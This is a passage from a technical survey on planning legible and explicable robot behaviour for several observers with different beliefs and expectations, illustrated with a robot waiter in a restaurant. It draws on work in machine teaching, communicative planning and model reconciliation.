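None of these experiments measured how the amount of computation grows with the number of observers. The estimates below are derived from the single-observer model and are not published results. They assume two possible tables and beliefs in steps of 0.05.

If the diners differ only in their starting beliefs, they share the same likelihood ratios and the robot needs to track only one belief, so the grid has 21 cells per tile for any number of diners. If their expectations differ, each diner adds a separate belief and multiplies the number of cells by 21:

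| Diners | Same expectations | Different expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 | 441 |
| 3 | 21 | 9,261 |
| 5 | 21 | 4,084,101 |

The amount of computation depends on how many different sets of expectations the observers have. If five diners all see the whole room and each interprets movements as either a regular or a first-time visitor would, the robot needs only 441 cells per tile. It also has to solve an MDP for each combination of table and set of expectations, which here means only four.

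A shared grid can be too coarse for some of the diners. Suppose the robot tracks the belief of a diner who started out undecided, using a grid whose last two points are 0.95 and 1. When this diner's belief is 0.95, a diner who started at 0.10 is at 0.68, so the grid has no points between 0.68 and 1 for the second diner. Spacing the points evenly in log-odds would treat the two diners more equally, but it would need cut-offs near 0 and 1.

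Searching forward from the start avoids most of the growth. If everyone sees everything, the number of possible histories doesn't depend on how many people are watching. AO* or UCT would only have to update more beliefs at each step, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of diners. But with more diners, different histories would lead to the same list of beliefs less often, so the search could reuse fewer results. Partial views can also multiply the possible outcomes. If each of five diners may or may not notice the waiter, one movement can produce 32 patterns of sightings.

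### The extra cost of a worst-case objective

With an average objective, the weighted sum of the diners' scores serves as an ordinary reward, so all of the belief-based algorithms above can work on the larger problem. When the objective is to maximize the lowest expected score, which diner has that score depends on the whole plan, so a single step isn't enough to determine whose understanding the robot should improve.

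A constrained solver handles this by maximizing a number *z* while requiring every diner's expected score to be at least *z*. For a discounted problem on a grid, the solver can treat the discounted number of times the robot takes each action in each cell as an unknown. Each diner's score is then a weighted sum of these unknowns, so the problem becomes a linear program with one extra constraint per diner. With three diners, 100 tiles and five actions, the program has about 4.6 million unknowns.

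The solution may involve chance. In the earlier example with three actions, the solver would toss a coin between a and c to give both diners an expected belief of 0.65. If the designer doesn't allow coin tosses, the best choice is b, which a solver can't find by optimizing a weighted average. The robot then needs a multi-objective solver that keeps every plan that might be the best compromise, and there can be a very large number of them.

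Protecting the worst-informed diner on each trip also requires a running total for each diner. Recording three totals at 21 levels each would raise the number of cells per tile from 9,261 to about 86 million.

Choosing from a list of finished plans is much simpler. For three diners and 200 plans, the robot calculates 600 scores and can then apply any rule to them, including one that chooses the plan with the best worst-case score. The work grows only in proportion to the number of diners. But the planner doesn't model what anyone will see or believe when it produces the list, so the list may not contain a plan that works well for all three diners.

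## When one plan can serve everyone, and what to do when none can

Scoring more candidate plans helps only if at least one plan works for all the observers. Whether such a plan exists depends on how the observers differ. The cases below assume that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Results without a named source are derivations from that model, not published theorems.

### Same expectations, different starting beliefs

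Suppose every diner sees the whole room and expects the same behaviour from a robot waiter bound for a given table. There are two tables, the waiter is going to the lower one, and the diners differ only in what they believed at the start. As explained earlier, each step then has the same likelihood ratio for all of them, so it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

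new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

If one route has reached a ratio of 4 by some moment and another has reached only 2, the first leaves every diner with a higher belief in the lower table, whether that belief started at 0.1 or 0.9. So the robot can find the clearest route for that moment without knowing anyone's initial belief, as long as nobody had ruled out a table.

This agreement holds for a single moment but not always for a whole trip. Suppose one route gives an early hint, with a total ratio of 4 after the first step and still 4 after the second. Another gives a late hint, with 2 after the first step and 20 after the second. Adding up each diner's belief after the two steps gives:

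| Starting belief | Early hint | Late hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.94 |

The doubtful diner needs the strong evidence, even if it comes late, while the confident one is nearly sure after the early hint and would gain little from more.

Diners with different starting beliefs can also rank moves differently when the outcomes are random. Suppose one move is certain to give a ratio of 3, and another gives 12 or 1 with equal probability because the wheels may slip. For a diner who starts with a belief of 0.5, the first move is better, since the expected belief is 0.75 after it and 0.71 after the second. For a diner who starts at 0.1, the second move is better (0.34 instead of 0.25).

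Diners who agree on which route is clearest may still disagree about how long a detour it is worth. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises an undecided diner's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, but a diner who started at 0.95 only reaches 0.99 and might prefer a shorter route that keeps the food hot.

### More than two goals

With a third table by the window, diners can disagree even about a single moment. Suppose two diners each give the lower table a probability of 0.4. The first gives 0.5 to the upper table and 0.1 to the window table, and the second does the reverse. They agree on how probable each of three moves is for each destination:

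| Move | If lower | If upper | If window | First diner's new belief | Second diner's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away from the upper table | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Turn away from the window table | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Turn slightly away from both | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last two columns show the belief in the lower table. Each diner learns most from the move that gives evidence against the table they suspected. The slight turn is a compromise, and with these numbers it also has the highest average.

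Sometimes the robot can still find a move that is best for everyone. For each rival goal *r*, let *o*ᵣ be the observer's starting odds on *r* against the true goal, and let *L*ᵣ be the likelihood ratio in favour of the true goal over *r*. Then:

belief in the true goal = 1 / (1 + sum of *o*ᵣ / *L*ᵣ over all rivals)

If one history has at least as high a ratio as another against every rival, it is at least as good for every observer, whatever they believed at the start. The robot can compare the ratios without knowing those beliefs. If each history has the higher ratio against a different rival, some starting beliefs would make two observers disagree about which history is better.

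### Opposite expectations

When people expect different behaviour from the robot, the same action can raise one person's belief in the true goal and lower another's. In the extreme case, a first-time visitor expects a waiter heading for the lower table to act exactly as a regular would expect if the waiter were heading for the upper table, and vice versa. A move with a ratio of 4 for the regular then has a ratio of 1/4 for the visitor.

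If both diners start out undecided, their beliefs in the lower table always add up to 1. Every route therefore leaves the average at 0.5, so an equally weighted average objective scores a route that fully informs one diner while misleading the other the same as a route that reveals nothing. The worst-case objective selects the route that reveals nothing, and a faster planner would not change either result.

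Expectations are rarely exact opposites. The waiter may have a move that both diners take as a weak sign of the lower table. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for each diner, making the move once raises their beliefs from 0.5 to 0.55, and making it five times raises them to 0.71. This assumes that the diners treat each repetition as new evidence, which is doubtful if they see one long curve as a single decision.

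Two moves that each mislead somebody can also work in combination. Suppose one move has a ratio of 3 for the regular and 0.5 for the visitor, and another has 0.5 for the regular and 3 for the visitor. After both moves, the ratios multiply to 1.5 for each diner, and both beliefs are 0.6. After only the first move, though, one diner's belief is 0.33, which matters if that diner acts on it.

### Separate views

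Conflicting expectations matter less when people see different parts of the room. The waiter can follow the wall while the regular is watching and drive straight while the visitor is watching, so each sees only movements that make sense to them.

This takes longer, and one diner has to wait. Suppose the direct trip takes ten steps and reveals nothing until the robot waiter arrives. A two-step swerve in front of a diner raises that diner's belief from 0.5 to 0.9. With one swerve for each of two diners, the trip takes 14 steps. If the two beliefs rise after the third and ninth steps, they average 0.81 and 0.64 over the trip. The robot should probably begin with the diner who needs more time to get ready. Five diners with separate views would need ten extra steps, doubling the length of the direct trip.

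The second diner may also draw conclusions while the waiter is out of sight. In the earlier example of the empty aisle, an attentive diner's belief fell from 0.5 to 0.2 because they had expected to see the waiter by then. A swerve with a ratio of 9 would have raised that belief from 0.5 to 0.9, but from 0.2 it raises the belief only to 0.69.

### A plan that everyone expects

Suppose each observer has a set of plans they would expect from the robot. The robot's behavior can be explicable to everyone only if at least one plan belongs to every set and the robot can carry it out.

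*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a case where no single plan fits what both observers expect. A rescue robot in a damaged building has to collect tools from a human teammate and then gather data at a point called P5. A commander follows the operation from outside, and both people have outdated maps. The commander expects the robot to fetch the tools from where the teammate is and then take a short passage from P4 to P5. The teammate thinks that passage is blocked, so he expects to meet the robot partway before it takes a longer route. The robot's own best plan is to meet the teammate at P4. Neither person expects this, and the robot can't follow either of their plans because both rely on a path that is no longer open.

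People may accept a plan that is slightly worse than the best one they can think of. Suppose the visitor and the regular imagine these costs for the waiter's three routes:

| Route | Cost according to the visitor | Cost according to the regular | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 14 | 40% |
| Curve | 12 | 12 | 20% |
| Wall | 15 | 10 | 50% |

If each diner expects only the lowest-cost route, the visitor expects the straight line and the regular expects the wall, so no route meets both expectations. If both accept any route up to 20% above the lowest cost, both accept the curve. If the waiter's arm makes the curve impossible, the next option is the straight line, which requires a tolerance of 40%. Choosing the feasible route that needs the least tolerance is a worst-case objective, because the tolerance each route needs depends on the less forgiving diner.

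A designer can't choose how tolerant people are and would have to measure it. Tolerance also doesn't help if an observer thinks the plan is impossible. The teammate thinks this of the rescue robot's plan because it uses the passage from P4 to P5, and so would reject it no matter how tolerant they were.

### Teaching a mixed class with one lesson

Researchers in machine teaching study a similar problem, in which a teacher knows exactly how each student learns but must choose one set of examples for the whole class. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that even this teacher generally can't teach every student perfectly. The teacher can instead aim for the best result for the worst student or for the average student.

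Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, calculated how many examples it takes to bring every student within a permitted error of the right answer. In one case, the students estimate the mean of some quantity and start with different guesses. Unless all the guesses are already close enough, the number of examples is:

((highest guess − lowest guess) / (2 × permitted error) − 1) × *σ*² / *σ*₀²

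The teacher rounds this up and always needs at least one example. Here *σ*² is the variance the students expect in the examples, and *σ*₀² is the variance of their starting beliefs, which is small for stubborn students. If the guesses span 4 units, the permitted error is 0.1 and the two variances are equal, the class needs 19 examples. The number of students doesn't appear in the formula. As with diners who differ only in their starting beliefs, enough evidence convinces all the students, and the most extreme ones determine how much is needed.

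In the other case, the students estimate the slope of a line but pull their estimates towards zero to different degrees. One set of examples can bring all of them close to the true slope, but no finite set can teach the exact slope to two students who differ in this way. In a simulation with 1,000 students and a true slope of 1, it took 45 examples to bring everyone within 0.1. Grouping similar students into 12 sections reduced the total to 12 examples, one per section. Teaching every student individually would have taken 1,000. Dividing the students at random did not help, because each section needed about as many examples as the whole class.

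*Iterative Classroom Teaching* has a related proof for students who also learn at different speeds. The upper bound on the number of examples needed stops growing with class size once there are more students than dimensions in the concept.

Teaching a task to several learners with one demonstration is harder. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) considers simulated learners that see which actions a teacher takes in certain states, infer the reward behind them, and then make their own plans. Each learner has its own model of what the actions do. According to the paper, one demonstration can teach two learners the target reward if and only if that reward gives both of them the same optimal policy. The journal version, *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021), claims only that the shared optimal policy is necessary.

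If the two learners should act differently in some state, any action the teacher demonstrates there is wrong for one of them, but if the teacher leaves the state out, neither learns what to do there. In an example from the 2021 paper, a learner can settle for a reward of 1 per step or try for a more distant reward of 2 per step. One learner's attempts always succeed, while the other's succeed with probability *p*. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second learner should settle for the smaller reward if *p* is below about 0.11, so in that case no single demonstration suits both.

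Lopes and Melo therefore propose showing the common parts to the whole class and the rest to each learner individually. They measured effort as the number of demonstrated examples divided by the number of states. In a simulated lesson on brushing teeth, one of two learners couldn't hold two objects at once. Separate lessons took 0.9, and the mixed method took 0.8 with no loss of performance. A single lesson for both learners took 0.5 and lowered average performance by 4% when it was designed for one of them, and took 0.4 and lowered it by 50% when it was designed for the other. In a lesson on addition, one learner had to write down the carried digit and the other could remember it. The mixed method saved no effort because the two procedures were too different.

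Melo and Lopes also describe a compromise in which the whole class sees one demonstration, chosen to minimize the sum of the learners' squared losses. This takes the least effort, but some learners may not fully learn the task.

### How watching a robot differs from learning a task

A diner only has to work out where the waiter is going, not how to deliver the food, so the requirement that everyone have the same optimal policy doesn't apply. An observer deciding which of a few goals an agent has can learn from an action that isn't optimal in their model, like the step south in the earlier maze. The curve raises both the visitor's and the regular's beliefs to 0.55, even though they expect different best routes.

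Observers who agree on the best route to a goal may still learn different amounts from the same plan. Suppose two diners both think a robot waiter going to the lower table has a 0.8 probability of starting straight ahead. For a waiter going to the upper table, the first diner puts that probability at 0.2 and the second at 0.8. After a straight start, the first diner's belief that the robot is going to the lower table rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the second diner's stays at 0.5. To tell whether one plan can inform everyone, the robot therefore also has to know how each person would expect it to move if it had a different goal.

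Teachers also have more freedom than the waiter in choosing their examples. In the slope simulation, the students who pulled their estimates hardest towards zero got a single example that implied a slope of about 10.5, which brought them close to the true slope of 1. Legible motion exaggerates in a similar way, but the waiter's movements have to form a continuous route to the table, and each exaggeration takes time. The waiter can't repeat the same movement 45 times. Zhu and colleagues also judge a lesson by what the students have learned at the end, whereas a diner needs to know before the waiter arrives.

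### Adding messages to movements

If no movement informs everyone, the robot can say or display where it is going. A message can have the same meaning for people who interpret movements differently. In the earlier example, after the robot waiter followed the wall, the regular's belief that it was going to the lower table was 0.90 and the visitor's was 0.30. Suppose the waiter then announces "lower table", and both diners think a robot going to that table is four times as likely to say this as one going to the upper table. The regular's belief rises to 0.97 and the visitor's to 0.63. With more than two tables, a message that names the destination is evidence against every other table, so it helps everyone who understands it.

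Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 model, the communicative OAMDP, includes messages. In their maze with five goals, the robot's movements leave A, C and E equally likely. The message "green" then counts against E and "square" counts against A, which leaves the observer with C. If one observer suspected A and another suspected E, "square" would help the first and "green" would help the second.

In this example, the robot waits to send "green" until its movements have made another green goal, D, unlikely. Miura and Zilberstein present this as an advantage of planning movements and messages together. But their update multiplies the evidence from movements and messages, so the final belief is the same in either order, and an earlier message would have raised the belief in C sooner. Waiting makes more sense if each message carries a penalty and the movements might make a message unnecessary.

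Messages also make planning slower. With nine movements and five message options, including silence, the robot has 45 combinations at each step. UCT, the search algorithm that simulates many trips, normally has to try every combination. Miura and Zilberstein split each decision in two, for example by choosing the message first and then the movement. The search can then largely avoid a false message without testing it with each movement.

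The experiments compared split and ordinary UCT on 60 random mazes and 30 waste-sorting problems, with 10,000 simulations per step. In half of the mazes, the aim was to hide the goal. Splitting helped on some problems, most clearly in waste sorting, and did worse on only a few. Because the experiments compared search methods and had no human participants, they don't show how much the messages improved an observer's understanding.

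### Alerts that depend on what people know

People may need different messages even when they speak the same language. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that alerts an operator supervising several drones. RSA stands for Rational Speech Acts, a model in which a speaker chooses words by working out how the listener will interpret them. In the paper's opening example, one drone hits strong wind and another is about to run out of battery. An operator who expects strong wind will understand a short alert about it, so the assistant can quickly move on to the battery. Another operator needs the full message about the wind, which delays the battery alert.

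The assistant estimates how much attention each alert will draw to each property of the drones. The operator's new belief is a weighted average of the truth and the old belief, with attention as the weight on the truth. For example, if the operator gave the true wind speed a probability of 0.2 and the alert draws attention to it with a weight of 0.7, that probability rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. A detailed message takes three time steps and a beep takes one, and the operator can't take in another alert until the current one ends.

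Das and colleagues tested the method in 800 simulated trials with four drones and seven time steps. Planning ahead and modelling the operator's starting beliefs each improved the results, and combining them worked best. In one trial with four problems in quick succession, the simplest version had time for only two detailed messages. The full version used a beep, a short alert and one detailed message, and raised the score from 9.65 to 12.29. The full version's advantage was largest when there were many problems or they came close together.

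The full version was given the simulated operator's exact beliefs and what would happen to the drones, so it was almost certain to win. The study included no human participants, and the system planned for one operator at a time. If both operators in the opening example heard the same loudspeaker, the short alert would confuse one and the detailed message would delay the battery warning for the other. Separate headsets would avoid this conflict. Similarly, a robot waiter could send a message to one diner's phone instead of announcing it to the whole room.

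### Explanations for several people

A robot can also correct the beliefs that make its plan look strange, and it can treat several people as one person whose model is uncertain. In *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati treat facts in everyone's model as known and facts in only some models as possible. The robot then looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes its plan optimal in the most favourable combination of possible facts and workable in the least favourable one. This guarantees that the plan is optimal in every model in between. For the rescue robot, three corrections are enough: one path is closed, and two others are open. The commander already knew one of these facts, but the teammate didn't. In the 2018 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues, this method took 292 seconds for 16 possible models, while handling each model separately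 took 936 seconds. Asking questions can shorten the explanation for one person whose model is uncertain, but for a group the robot has to include every correction that somebody needs or speak to people individually.

### Changing the room

A designer can also change the surroundings so that people's expectations agree. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues use environment design to make behaviour explicable, and they find the best design by search. In the earlier example with three routes, a row of planters could block both the straight line and the curve. Only the route along the wall would be left, so the visitor and the regular would both expect the waiter to take it, without any tolerance for extra cost.

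This works even for diners the robot knows nothing about, as long as they can see the planters. The robot doesn't need to compute anyone's beliefs during the trip. But every delivery now takes the longer route, and the diners have to walk around the planters too. The change is therefore easier to justify in a restaurant where the robot makes the same trip hundreds of times than at a single event.

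A change that makes a route explicable can also make the destination less clear. If the planters force the waiter to follow the wall to both tables, diners who see it there can't tell which table it is going to. To make the goal clear, the designer would want the routes to different tables to separate early, for example by moving the tables further apart or giving the kitchen two doors. A mirror could help a diner whose back is to the approaching waiter, without changing the waiter's route.

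### Serving subgroups separately

If the differences remain, the robot can use a different plan for each subgroup. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest grouping people by how they interpret the robot, since random groups contain nearly as much variety as the whole class. In a restaurant, the host could ask arrivals whether they have been there before and seat regulars and visitors in different areas. The waiter would follow the wall in one area and drive straight in the other.

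In the earlier example with 80% regulars, always following the wall gave an average belief of 0.78 but served the visitors poorly. With separate areas, everyone's belief would be 0.90.

But the two groups share a room, unlike classes that a teacher can put in separate classrooms. A regular may see the robot waiter drive straight towards a visitor's table and conclude that it is going somewhere else. This matters mainly if the regular is about to cross its path. The robot then has to plan for both people or send a signal that both understand.
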